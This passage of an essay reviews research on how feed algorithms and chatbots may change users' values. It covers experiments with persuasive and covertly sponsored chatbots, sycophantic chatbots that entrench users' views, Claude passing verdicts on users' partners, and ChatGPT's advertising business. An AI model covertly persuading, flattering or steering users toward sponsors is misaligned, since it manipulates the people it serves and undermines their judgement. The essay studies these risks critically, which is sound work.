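$b$ is the effect of her own feed, and $c$ is the effect of living among people who use it. Her friends may repeat what they read, for instance, and politicians and journalists may write what the algorithm rewards. An experiment compares people whose $x_i$ differs while $\bar{x}$ stays practically the same, so it measures only $b$. Giving the algorithm to everyone would move each person by $b + c$.

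Suppose an experiment finds that $b$ is 1 point on a 100-point scale. If $c$ is 10, giving everyone the algorithm would move society by 11 points. If $c$ is −1, perhaps because parents and teachers notice the change and push back, giving everyone the algorithm would have no net effect. The experiment would give the same result in both cases.

Experiments that find $b$ close to zero leave room for a large $c$, but they aren't evidence for one. If the result would have been the same whether or not $c$ was large, someone who thought before the experiment that there was a one in five chance of a large $c$ should still think so afterwards. In practice, several such results should probably make her a little more doubtful, because most explanations of how a feed could change a society begin with its effect on individual users.

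Stray and colleagues expect that applying their changes to everyone would reduce polarisation further, because less polarised people share less polarising material and writers who want an audience would have a reason to be more constructive. They acknowledge that their experiment can't measure this. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) approaches the problem with a model that can vary the share of a network's users an intervention covers. In its version of a chronological feed, people engage less on average but spread their attention more evenly among the accounts they already follow. The model describes attention rather than values, and its results depend on the assumed rules of behaviour.

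The television studies avoid part of this difficulty because whole villages and towns received a channel at once. Their results therefore include some of the effect neighbours had on one another, but not any effect on national politics that also reached places without the channel. A similar study of feeds would change the algorithm for all residents of randomly chosen towns and follow them for years.

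It would also need to measure values directly. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), people reranked their own feeds using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of values, which places compatible values close together and conflicting ones far apart. People tended to raise compatible values together, such as caring and universal concern, and seldom combined conflicting ones, such as tradition and independent thought. So people seem able to express fairly coherent values through feed settings. Researchers could ask each town's residents, including those who stop using the app, to rank the same values at the start and again five years later.

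## What conversations with chatbots do to values

A chatbot can ask someone why she holds a view, answer her reasons, and try another argument if the first one fails, while a feed can only choose among things that other people have made. That might give the chatbot more influence over her values than a feed has, and several experiments from 2026 offer evidence on this question.

### Arguing about one case

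*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) studied 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong. Each participant read eight short descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job poorly, and rated how immoral each was from 1 to 9. After each rating, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes. In four of the conversations, the chatbot discussed the behaviour and tried to change the rating without saying so. In the other four, it chatted about something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Participants rated the behaviour again after each conversation, and 47 of them gave a third rating about two weeks later.

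If the first rating was above 5, the chatbot raised considerations in favour of leniency, such as the pressure the person was under or the chance to put things right. If it was below 5, the chatbot raised considerations in favour of strictness, such as foreseeable harm. At exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. These were the average ratings:

| | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
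| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Unrelated chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

People moved in whichever direction the chatbot pushed. Teng and colleagues say the effect grew over the two weeks, but the differences between the second and third ratings weren't statistically significant.

The first worry is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to be less extreme on a second measurement. Suppose a student's settled view of the manager is a 6, but her ratings vary by a point or two with her mood. If she happens to say 8, the chatbot argues for leniency, but she would probably have given a lower rating a fortnight later anyway. If she happens to say 4, it argues for strictness, but she would probably have given a higher rating anyway.

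The flat average for the unrelated chats doesn't rule out regression to the mean. If one of those ratings falls from 8 to 7 and another rises from 4 to 5, the average stays at 6. For a fair comparison, Teng and colleagues use unrelated chats that started from similar ratings in their supplement. Just after the conversation, the ratings the chatbot had argued about had changed significantly, but these matched ratings hadn't. Regression therefore doesn't explain the immediate effect.

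It may explain much of the lasting effect. Over the next two weeks, the matched ratings that had started above 5 fell significantly, while the ratings the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted, but the gap between the two groups also narrowed, so the chatbot may only have made people's ratings fall sooner. The whole drop in the leniency group was 0.67 points, so if the matched ratings fell by half a point over the same period, the chatbot's lasting effect would be less than 0.2. Teng and colleagues don't report how the two groups' changes from the first rating to the last compare, which would settle this. An overall index of persuasion was still higher for the moral conversations after two weeks, but for the unrelated chats this index lets rises and falls cancel out, so it has the same problem. A future experiment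 could avoid this by randomly assigning which way the chatbot argues.

Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues conclude from this that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them. This is a weak test, because people can like a chatbot and still notice what it is trying to do, and nobody asked participants whether the chatbot had been trying to change their minds.

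The title also implies more than the experiment measured, because people can change their judgment of a case without changing the standard they apply to it. A student who lowers her rating of the manager from 8 to 7 may have decided that his family was putting pressure on him, and still think that jobs should go to the people who do them best.

### Priorities that shift for a few minutes

An experiment by Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, came closer to measuring values. They asked 200 American adults to read three real dilemmas that people had posted online and write advice on each. One poster was deciding whether to take a better-paid job in another city when their partner liked the city they lived in. After writing each piece of advice, participants filled in part of a questionnaire, based on Schwartz's list of values, that asks how much they resemble people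 with various aims.

Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers instructed these chatbots to act as a "thinking partner" that helped people reason and never recommended anything, without naming any values in the instructions. The other 50 participants read a fixed, AI-written summary of the considerations. Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma.

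Rahman and colleagues scored how far each person ranked personal interests above obligations to others. They combined four groups of values: openness to change ($O$), self-enhancement ($E$), conservation ($C$), which includes tradition and security, and self-transcendence ($T$), which includes caring for others. Each is measured relative to the person's average answer:

$$\text{personal focus} = \frac{4O + 3E}{7} - \frac{C + T}{2}$$

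Compared with reading the summary, talking to ChatGPT raised this score by 0.43 points, Claude by 0.38 and Gemini by 0.31, on a questionnaire with a six-point scale. These effects are 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. If both groups had started level and their scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen chatbot user would score higher than a randomly chosen summary reader about 60 to 64 percent of the time. Most of the change came from self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power, while ratings of concern for others hardly fell.

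A few minutes later, after the third dilemma, the differences had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08 points, indistinguishable from zero. About a third of this narrowing happened because the readers' scores rose, so the chatbot users' scores hadn't quite returned to their starting level.

It isn't clear why three different chatbots moved people the same way. Rahman and colleagues suspect that the models reflect the priorities of the wealthy Western societies whose writing they learned from. That is possible, but the participants were themselves American, and how much of a chatbot's wording they reused didn't explain who shifted. The conversations also took nearly four minutes longer than reading the summary, so some of the effect may have come from thinking about the dilemma for longer.

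Rahman and colleagues distinguish a person's general ranking of her values, which changes over years, from the values uppermost in her mind during a particular decision. They don't claim to have changed anyone's lasting values. But even a brief change in the values uppermost in her mind could matter if, for example, she accepts a job before the change wears off.

The two experiments gave different results on how long a chatbot's influence lasts, possibly because they tested different things. Teng and colleagues asked about the same eight cases again, so a participant could remember a point about the manager and reapply it. Rahman and colleagues used a new dilemma and asked about general priorities. A good argument about one case might well stay with people while a general change of emphasis faded. But a general shift can last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite a half-hour exercise, designed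 to change people's values, whose effects researchers could still detect four weeks later. It didn't involve a chatbot, but a chatbot could presumably deliver something similar.

### Sponsored books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested chatbots with a commercial aim, unlike the two earlier chatbots. In two preregistered experiments, 2,012 regular readers of eBooks chose a book to keep from a catalogue of more than 5,000. The software secretly chose a fifth of the books at random to treat as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

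| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, near the top of the results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, listed first with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

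About 20 percent of people would have chosen a sponsored book by chance. Replacing the search page with a chatbot did not by itself significantly change the share who chose one. That share more than doubled when the chatbot was told to persuade people, with all five models.

The chatbots praised sponsored books lavishly, but making the alternatives less appealing seemed to matter more. They added caveats to the other books or described them in a flat sentence or two. The more they did this in a conversation, the more likely the user was to choose a sponsored book. This is only a correlation, since the chatbots chose their own tactics, but it suggests that a regulator who checked only for false claims about sponsored products would miss a lot.

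The labels lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant. Given the margins of error, they may have lowered it by as much as 12 points or not at all, so the result doesn't show that labels are useless. Salvi and colleagues also tested the labels in a separate study about two weeks after the first, which makes the comparison less secure than one within a single experiment. Still, more than half of people chose a sponsored book even after a clear warning.

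The researchers then offered participants a dollar instead of the book. Between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no significant differences between the conditions. Salvi and colleagues infer that the chatbots had produced genuine conviction. This inference seems too strong, because most people in every condition preferred a dollar to a book that typically cost about seven dollars. The result shows only that people who had used a persuasive chatbot were about as attached to their choice as the other participants.

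When participants learned which books were sponsored and could choose again, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 points in the persuasion conditions and by 1.2 points with the search page. This is close to the test suggested for Marta's companion app, telling her how the company had chosen its replies and seeing whether she still wanted to talk to it. On balance, roughly one in seven of those who had kept their book changed their minds. The others may have liked the book or not thought it worth reconsidering.

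Buying a thriller instead of a memoir doesn't require a change in taste, let alone in values. The chatbots may simply have changed what people believed about the books, as Stigler and Becker would expect. The three experiments compare as follows:

| | Moral chatbot | Thinking partner | Bookshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's task | Change a rating | Help people reason | Promote certain books |
| Commercial aim | No | No | Yes |
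| Outcome | Verdicts on particular acts | Order of general values | Choice of a book |
| Last measurement | Two weeks later | One task later | Same session |
| Result at that point | Uncertain, because of regression | Almost gone | Most who kept the book still kept it |

Combining the most worrying entry in each row does not show that commercial chatbots can permanently change people's values, because each result may depend on something the other experiments lacked. For example, people may let a shop's chatbot choose their holiday reading because the choice matters little, but resist the same chatbot if it tells them how to treat their parents.

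### Suggestions and agreement

A chatbot can also influence people's opinions while helping them express them. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. They gave some participants a writing assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant influenced the opinions in those participants' posts and in a survey they took afterwards.

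*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of shift in two experiments with a total of 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Teng and colleagues note that attitudes shifted even when people were warned beforehand about the assistant's bias, which is consistent with the weak effect of the labels in the bookshop.

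The process of writing may explain some of this. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026), which drew on interviews with 19 people about writing with AI and an analysis of 1,291 writing sessions, found that reading and judging suggestions replaced some of the thinking people would otherwise have done. They felt in full control because they could edit or reject any sentence, but they got less practice at coming up with their own. Hershock fears that people will keep choosing but lose the habit of forming intentions, and this is a small example.

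An opinion about the death penalty is closer to a value than a choice of book, and it may rest on a principle about punishment. But these experiments measured people's attitudes soon after they finished writing. They don't show whether such principles changed, or whether the new attitudes lasted after people talked to a friend who disagreed.

All these systems pushed people towards something. When Marta's app takes her side against her friends, it instead reinforces what she already thinks. Experiments suggest that such flattery, or sycophancy, can make people's views harder to change. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Those who used a flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to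 repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again. *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (Rathje and colleagues, 2025) reports that brief conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's political attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged them had the opposite effect.

These results bear on Hershock's other fear, that machines will reflect people's existing values back to them. Someone who has quarrelled with her sister may value loyalty as much as ever after talking to a flattering chatbot, but she has lost a chance to notice that she isn't living up to it. The experiments measured participants' intentions immediately after the conversation, though, and a week of silence from her sister might make her reconsider.

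### Months of use and real conversations

Few experiments have followed people for longer. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks and measured their loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. People who used it more tended to do worse on all four. The researchers assigned the style and subject of the conversations at random, but participants chose how much to talk, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have talked more. The study didn't measure values. If Marta had taken part, the researchers might have learned that she was seeing less of her friends, but not whether she still thought friendship was important.

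Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined real conversations instead. The study was led by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and covered about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Another copy of Claude rated the transcripts, so that no researcher had to read them. One of its three main categories was "value judgment distortion potential", the risk that a person hands her moral judgements over to the AI and takes on its values in place of her own. Anthropic's summary gives these approximate rates:

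| Level | What the user does | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Occasionally asks for an opinion about values but makes up her own mind | 1 in 70 |
| Moderate | Regularly asks for verdicts, such as whether she is a good person | 1 in 210 |
| Severe | Leaves moral judgement to the AI as a matter of course | 1 in 2,100 |

The moderate and severe levels together came to 7,883 conversations. Most often, people asked Claude to judge someone they knew, or to say whether they had behaved badly themselves. Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and sometimes told users to leave them. Users almost always asked for these judgements and seldom argued with them. Anthropic concludes that users gave up their judgement voluntarily and weren't passively manipulated. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but the transcripts support the claim that users asked for the judgements. They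 don't show that Claude had to answer as it did, and Anthropic itself says that Claude could have redirected people to their own values instead of going along with such requests.

These figures measure risk, and a conversation can count as risky even if it does no harm. A woman who asks whether she was wrong to shout at her son, gets a sensible answer and apologises to him may have acted on the values she already had. Sharma and colleagues therefore looked for signs that distortion had actually occurred, such as a user returning to the conversation to say that she regretted following Claude's advice. They found such signs for distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations, for distorted actions in 0.018 percent, and for distorted value judgements in none.

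Sharma and colleagues warn against reading this as proof that no values changed. Each transcript covers a single conversation, and people who regret a decision may not come back to tell the chatbot. A deeper problem is that regret shows only that someone acted against values she still holds. If Claude had also changed the values by which she judges the outcome, she would be pleased with the advice, so the method would miss the most thorough changes.

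The study also leaves out whether people are losing the ability to judge for themselves, which is part of what worries Hershock. Its definition covers only what happens in a given situation, so someone who could judge for herself but asks Claude to do it counts the same as someone who no longer can.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, users gave more thumbs-up than average to those with a moderate or severe risk of distortion, but fewer than average to those with signs of actual distortion in value judgements or actions. So people often like handing over a decision but dislike the consequences, which is one more reason to doubt ratings given straight after a conversation, including those that developers use for training. The share of risky conversations in this sample also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, because the people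 who leave ratings may have changed as well as the conversations.

### The experiment still missing

None of these studies tests the claim that a chatbot which learns to make money will change its users' values and reduce their ability to revise them. Testing it would require a chatbot that adapts to its users over many months. In the experiments on moral judgements, books and writing, researchers told the system what to promote, whereas the worry about optimisers is that they will find a way to change people without being told to.

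Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to use one of three versions of the same assistant for a year. The first would learn from return visits and purchases. The second would learn from whether users still thought its help was worthwhile a month later. The third wouldn't adapt. A fourth group would go without an assistant, as far as that is practical. If the first version changed people's values more than the others did, learning from visits and purchases would be the likely cause, since the assistants would otherwise be identical.

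Every participant would complete a full questionnaire about values before the experiment, every few months during it, and six months after it ended. The researchers would also need to check whether people applied those values to cases they had never discussed with the assistant, because Owen might still endorse thrift on the questionnaire after he has stopped mending things.

Measuring the power to revise values is harder. Researchers could give each person a strong argument against something she values, a few days to think about it and someone to discuss it with. She wouldn't have to change her mind. Independent judges who didn't know which assistant she had used would assess whether she had understood and answered the argument, and the researchers would compare their assessment with one made at the start. At the end, the researchers would tell her what her assistant had been learning to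 maximise and ask whether she was content with how she had changed.

Such an experiment would have to be large. If the real effect were a tenth of a standard deviation, about the size of the shift that X's algorithm produced, each group would need roughly 1,570 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it:

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.1^2} \approx 1570$$

The experiment would also raise an ethical problem, because researchers would expose people to a system they suspect of doing harm. Volunteers would have to know that the assistant might try to influence them, which could change the result. A cheaper and less troubling option is to use tests that companies already run. If a company keeps some users on an older version of a chatbot for a year while others use the new one, it could invite both groups, including people who have since left, to answer independent researchers'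 questions about their values.

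## Whether the commercial motive makes the difference

If commercial systems deserve special worry, it can't simply be because they influence values. Parents, schools, religions and governments all try to do the same, and many of them start earlier than any app and try harder. Owen, for example, learned to mend things from his parents long before he owned a phone. Some of these influences have also been much more coercive. The Soviet Union enrolled most of its schoolchildren in the Young Pioneers, which taught them loyalty to the Communist Party, and a child with doubts couldn't leave as easily as a user can delete an app.

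Commerce adds a payment that depends on what people do, not on how they fare. A farmer who brings up his daughter to love farming may be hoping for a successor, but he will see if she is miserable. A company that shows advertisements during Ruth's evenings of short videos earns as much from an evening she regrets as from one she enjoys, and may never learn which was which. Being paid this way does no damage as long as people do more of whatever benefits them, but they often don't.

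### When longer visits do less good

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest who empties the bowl may love chips, or may wish the host would move it. In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a thoughtful side. If a clip appeals to the impulsive side, the user moves to the next one without considering whether to leave. The thoughtful side decides whether to open the app, and the model treats that side's preferences as the user's real ones.

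Let $\bar v$ be the average value of a clip while she still wants to be there, and $W$ the value of whatever else she could do in the same time. After each clip, there is a chance $q$ that she wants another, and a chance $p$ that her impulsive side carries her on regardless. The average length of a visit, $T$, and its net benefit to her, $S$, are then

$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

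The first part of each formula covers the clips she wants, and the second covers those she watches only because she hasn't stopped. Suppose $\bar v = 1.4$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.8$, and the company can adjust only $p$:

| Chance that a clip carries her on | Clips per visit | Benefit to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 7 | 0 |
| 3/4 | None, because she stops visiting | 0 |

She watches most when the visits do her no good. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this happens whenever only $p$ varies and the clips are worth watching to begin with. The company can't see the problem in its own figures, because her visits would have been just as long if better clips had made her want seven instead of five, and she would then have gained 2.8 from each.

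In the model, the company wants only its users' welfare but mistakenly measures this by how long they stay. A charity could make the same mistake, so the profit motive matters here only once somebody notices. The charity could then gladly reduce $p$ to zero, whereas a company paid per clip would lose two sevenths of its income from her. Commerce therefore gives people a reason to keep a bad score after they have seen the damage, or to avoid looking for any. Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers* mentions research leaked from Meta in 2021, which showed that the company knew Instagram could harm teenage girls.

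Ruth's tastes stay fixed in this model. It explains how an app could profit from the nights when she scrolls until two in the morning, but not why she would stop caring about novels.

### Predicting people for a living

The best-known account of a commercial motive for changing people is Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). Zuboff, a social psychologist who taught at Harvard Business School, argued that internet companies collect far more data about people than they need to run their services, use the surplus to predict what people will do, and sell the predictions to other businesses. Because customers pay more for predictions that come true, the companies compete to make them more certain, and the surest way to do that is to cause the predicted behaviour. One of her examples is Pokémon Go, a game that sent players around town hunting cartoon creatures with their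 phones. Businesses paid its maker to draw players to their premises.

Zuboff explains why companies would move from predicting people to shaping them, the step Hershock describes. But following a cartoon creature into a McDonald's changes a person's route without changing her values. The writer Cory Doctorow objected in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020) that Zuboff too readily accepts the industry's claims about how persuasive it is. He has a point, since companies that sell advertising have an incentive to exaggerate how well it works.

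In December 2024, Cambridge researchers Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn extended the worry to chatbots. They foresee an "intention economy" in which companies collect signs of what people plan to do and trade on them. A University of Cambridge summary describes this as the attention economy "plotted in time", because it would connect what holds people's attention, and how they talk, to the choices they make. According to the abstract in The Living Library's *Beware the Intention Economy*, those choices range from picking a hotel to picking a political candidate.

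The early signs listed in Millennium Post's *Converting thoughts into currency* were slight. One was a set of Apple tools that predict what a user might do next and suggest an app for it, which falls well short of a market in human plans. OpenAI has since built something closer to what Chaudhary and Penn had in mind.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

Digiday's *From hatred to hiring* (2025) recounts that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called advertising a "last resort" and said in May 2024 that combining advertisements with AI was "uniquely unsettling" to him. OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 31 August they were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to the company's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* reports that by 21 October more than 100,000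 advertisers had run campaigns and the advertisements were available in 89 countries. AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Is Expanding To New Markets And Exploring New Ad Formats* cites an estimate of about 60,000 active advertisers early that month, so many seem to have tried the service and left. Ten months into the business, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads increases its market presence in 44 countries* announced a reseller to sign up local advertisers.

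AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You* describes how the system picks an advertisement. A separate language model, called the orchestrator, reads the conversation and summarises what the user seems to want. If someone asks about a two-day trip to Yosemite and then about a shoe brand's new range, the orchestrator might search for hiking shoes, even though the user never connected the two questions. The system filters and scores the advertisements it finds, and the best ones go into an auction. OpenAI says it considers whether an advertisement would be useful to the user before it considers the bid, so the highest bidder can lose. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* notes that OpenAI also counts showing no advertisement as a normal, successful result.

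If users agree to personalised advertisements, the orchestrator also draws on their earlier conversations. An OpenAI manager told AdExchanger that if the hiking shoes went on sale a few days later, the user might see the offer while asking for help with a work email.

This is a trade in intentions in one sense, because OpenAI infers what a person is planning and auctions the chance to reach her. But advertisers don't get the intentions themselves, because OpenAI doesn't show them the conversations or the orchestrator's searches. The system as described also responds to plans people already have. Chaudhary and Penn fear that companies will go on to change those plans. To do that, OpenAI would have to influence what ChatGPT says.

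OpenAI promises not to do this. Its *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) states that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" and that the company does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI may embed sponsored content directly into ChatGPT responses* describes an option that OpenAI's staff had reportedly discussed, in which ChatGPT would favour sponsored products in its answers. The first commitment rejects that option. The second rules out optimising for the score that caused the harm in the model of impulsive users.

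Outsiders can check only part of this. In buchodi's *How ChatGPT serves ads*, a researcher captured the data that ChatGPT sends to phones and found that advertisements arrive as separate items alongside the text. One account received six advertisements in six conversations, each matched to the topic. This is consistent with OpenAI's description, but it can't show how the company trained the model that writes the answers. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, also complains that users can't tell whether someone has adjusted the answers to slightly favour a product.

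Advertising could also affect the answers without anyone breaking the promise on purpose. If OpenAI ran A/B tests of ChatGPT and judged the versions by revenue, it might keep one that happened to turn more conversations towards things people can buy, even though the model had never seen an advertisement. To prevent this, the company would have to keep advertising revenue out of its decisions about which model to release. Independent auditors could check whether it had done so, but users couldn't tell by comparing answers.

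Zoë Hitzig, an economist, resigned in February 2026 after two years as a researcher at OpenAI and gave her reasons in the *New York Times*. She didn't think advertising was wrong in itself, and she expected the first version of the ads to follow the company's principles, but she worried that the business would give OpenAI strong incentives to override its own rules in later versions. People tell ChatGPT about their illnesses and religious doubts, and she wrote that advertising built on what they disclose could manipulate them "in ways we don't have the tools to understand, let alone prevent", as quoted in AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were*.

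The sums support her concern about later versions. Advertising brings in $1 billion a year, or about a dollar per weekly ChatGPT user. Digiday's *OpenAI is already building the org chart of a mature ad business* (2026) cites a report that OpenAI's internal target is $100 billion by 2030. That would be about $83 for each of today's 1.2 billion weekly users. An analyst quoted in the article calls the target almost impossible, but a company trying to reach it will be under more pressure than one satisfied with a dollar per user.

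Two changes already point in the direction Hitzig feared. The advertisements first appeared in a shaded box with "sponsored" at the top, but AdExchanger found in October that the box was gone and the label had moved to the side. The more important change came in September, when OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* introduced Sponsored Agents, chatbots that speak for a business and that users can talk to after clicking on its advertisement. The promise to keep advertisements out of the answers is irrelevant here, because the whole conversation is an advertisement. Users choose to start it and know whose agent it is. But in the sponsored-book experiment, moving shoppers from a search page to a chatbot made little difference until the chatbot had instructions to sell, and a business would presumably give its agent such instructions.

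Anthropic, by contrast, announced in *Claude is a space to think*, also from February 2026, that Claude would stay free of advertising. It argued that if a user mentioned sleeping badly, an assistant funded by advertisements would have a reason to treat that as a chance to sell something. The argument is sound, though the decision cost Anthropic less than it would have cost OpenAI, because most of Anthropic's income comes from businesses and subscribers. Anthropic also did not rule out changing the policy, and said it would explain why if it did.

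### Rivals and collective traps

Economists usually reply that a company that treats its users badly will lose them to a better one. *Stop the AI Dooming*, an economist's essay on the stkarnick newsletter, says that earning and keeping people's trust should be crucial for AI companies. It adds that tastes vary widely, which could limit how manipulative AI can become. A company also lacks powers that a government has. It can't jail people for ignoring its recommendations, and they can usually switch to a competitor.

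The point about varied tastes is strong when a broadcaster sends everyone the same message, but a personalised system can push each person differently. Every advertiser would also like people to have a taste for buying things. In most campaigns on ChatGPT, advertisers pay by the click or by results such as sales, according to Digiday's *Six thousand brands later, ChatGPT ads still have a conversion problem* (2026). Such a business can make money from Owen when he wants carbon wheels, but almost none when he patches his coat. The shoe company and the airline disagree about what he should buy, but neither gains if he decides that he has enough. Hayek was right that rival producers pull consumers in different directions, but this doesn't help if all of them are pushing people to buy something.

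Competition protects people from harms they can see. Anthropic promoted its lack of ads, and OpenAI sells plans without them, so both companies evidently think that some users mind ads. A slow change in someone's values is much harder to notice than a banner ad. Ruth can't look for an app that won't weaken her love of novels if she doesn't know that hers is doing so.

Users may also know that a product is bad for them and still be unable to leave. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues tested this with real payments in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025). They asked American students how much money they would need to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while other students stayed on it, and then how much they would value everyone leaving together. In the 2023 version of the paper, TikTok users wanted $59 on average to leave alone, but would have paid $28 for everyone, including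 themselves, to leave. The figures for Instagram were $47 and $10.

Much of what these students valued about TikTok was not being the only one left out, so an economist who saw only the first set of answers would overestimate how much good it was doing them. The model by Kleinberg and colleagues cannot capture this, because in it the thoughtful side of each user simply stays away from a bad app. But if Ruth's friends all spend their evenings on the app, there is less for her to do elsewhere. Suppose $W$ falls from 1 to 0.8. The app can then keep her for up to 8.75 clips a visit before she gives it up, rather than 7. At 8.75 clips, a visit is no worse than her remaining alternatives, but it leaves her 1.75 worse off than if nobody had the app.

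So competition can fail even when users are well informed, because a rival can offer Ruth a better app but can't get her friends to spend their evenings with her again. It is uncertain how far this applies to chatbots. People can use ChatGPT happily whether or not anyone they know does, so the trap should be weaker, although companion apps would strengthen it if they kept enough people at home. Wishing that a product didn't exist is also different from having one's values changed by it and, if anything, the students who would pay to be rid of TikTok could still judge it.

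### Paying by the month

Perhaps people could escape the problem by paying for their assistants. A flat fee removes the reward for extra minutes and for clicks on advertisements. It doesn't remove the reward for keeping the customer. If a service charges a fee $f$ each month, and a share $c$ of its subscribers cancel each month, an average subscriber brings in

$$\frac{f}{c}$$

A subscriber paying $20 a month brings in an average of $400 if 5 percent of subscribers cancel each month, and $500 if 4 percent do. The company can earn the extra $100 by making the service more useful or by making people feel that they can't manage without it, and its accounts will look the same either way. Marta's companion app already runs on subscriptions, and people who come back to it tend to renew, so its maker still had a reason to keep the replies that led her to stop spending Thursdays with her friends.

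Subscriptions are still an improvement in some respects. A monthly bill gives the subscriber a regular occasion to ask whether the service is worth it, and no third party is paying for her attention. An assistant that people use for ten minutes a week could do well on subscriptions but would be nearly worthless to an advertiser. However, low-priced subscriptions can also carry advertisements, as OpenAI's $8-a-month Go plan does.

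Most people also don't pay. In December 2026 ChatGPT had more than 100 million paid subscriptions and over 1.2 billion weekly users, or about one subscription for every twelve users, according to company figures reported by the Russian trade site Sostav in *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн* (2026). If advertising changes people and subscriptions don't, the change will be concentrated among those who can't or won't pay. OpenAI argues that without advertisements many of these people would get a worse service or none, and it lets free users turn the advertisements off in exchange for fewer messages a day, as its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains.

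### What the law reaches

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest rule against manipulation by AI. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only when the technique materially distorts a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and thereby causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Article 5 also bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation in harmful ways. Fines can reach 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

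It is enough if a technique has this effect, even if no one at the company aimed at it, so the rule can cover optimisers. But the rule is about decisions, so a lawyer acting for Marta would have to identify which decision the app distorted, and she made dozens of small ones, none of which did her significant harm by itself. The case isn't hopeless, because the Act's preamble mentions harms that accumulate over time. Under the same passage, though, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, should not count as harmful manipulation in themselves. A case over Owen's values would be harder still, because if he now sincerely prefers buying to mending, his purchases are the decisions he wants to make.

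The proposed Digital Fairness Act could come closer. The European Commission consulted on it in 2025, asking about addictive design, misleading interfaces and unfair personalisation, and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so it will not bind anyone soon. A rule against addictive design would have one advantage over Article 5 because a regulator could ban a method, such as endless autoplay, without tracing any particular decision to it.

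American states have concentrated on companion chatbots and on the worst that can happen to their users. New York requires companies to have procedures for users who express thoughts of suicide, and to remind people regularly that they aren't talking to a human. California's law, in force since January 2026, has similar rules and adds protections for children, including a reminder every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. An early draft of the Californian bill would also have restricted unpredictable rewards and other tricks for getting users to spend more time with a companion. Of the bill's provisions, this one would have applied most directly to Marta, but legislators removed it before passing the bill.

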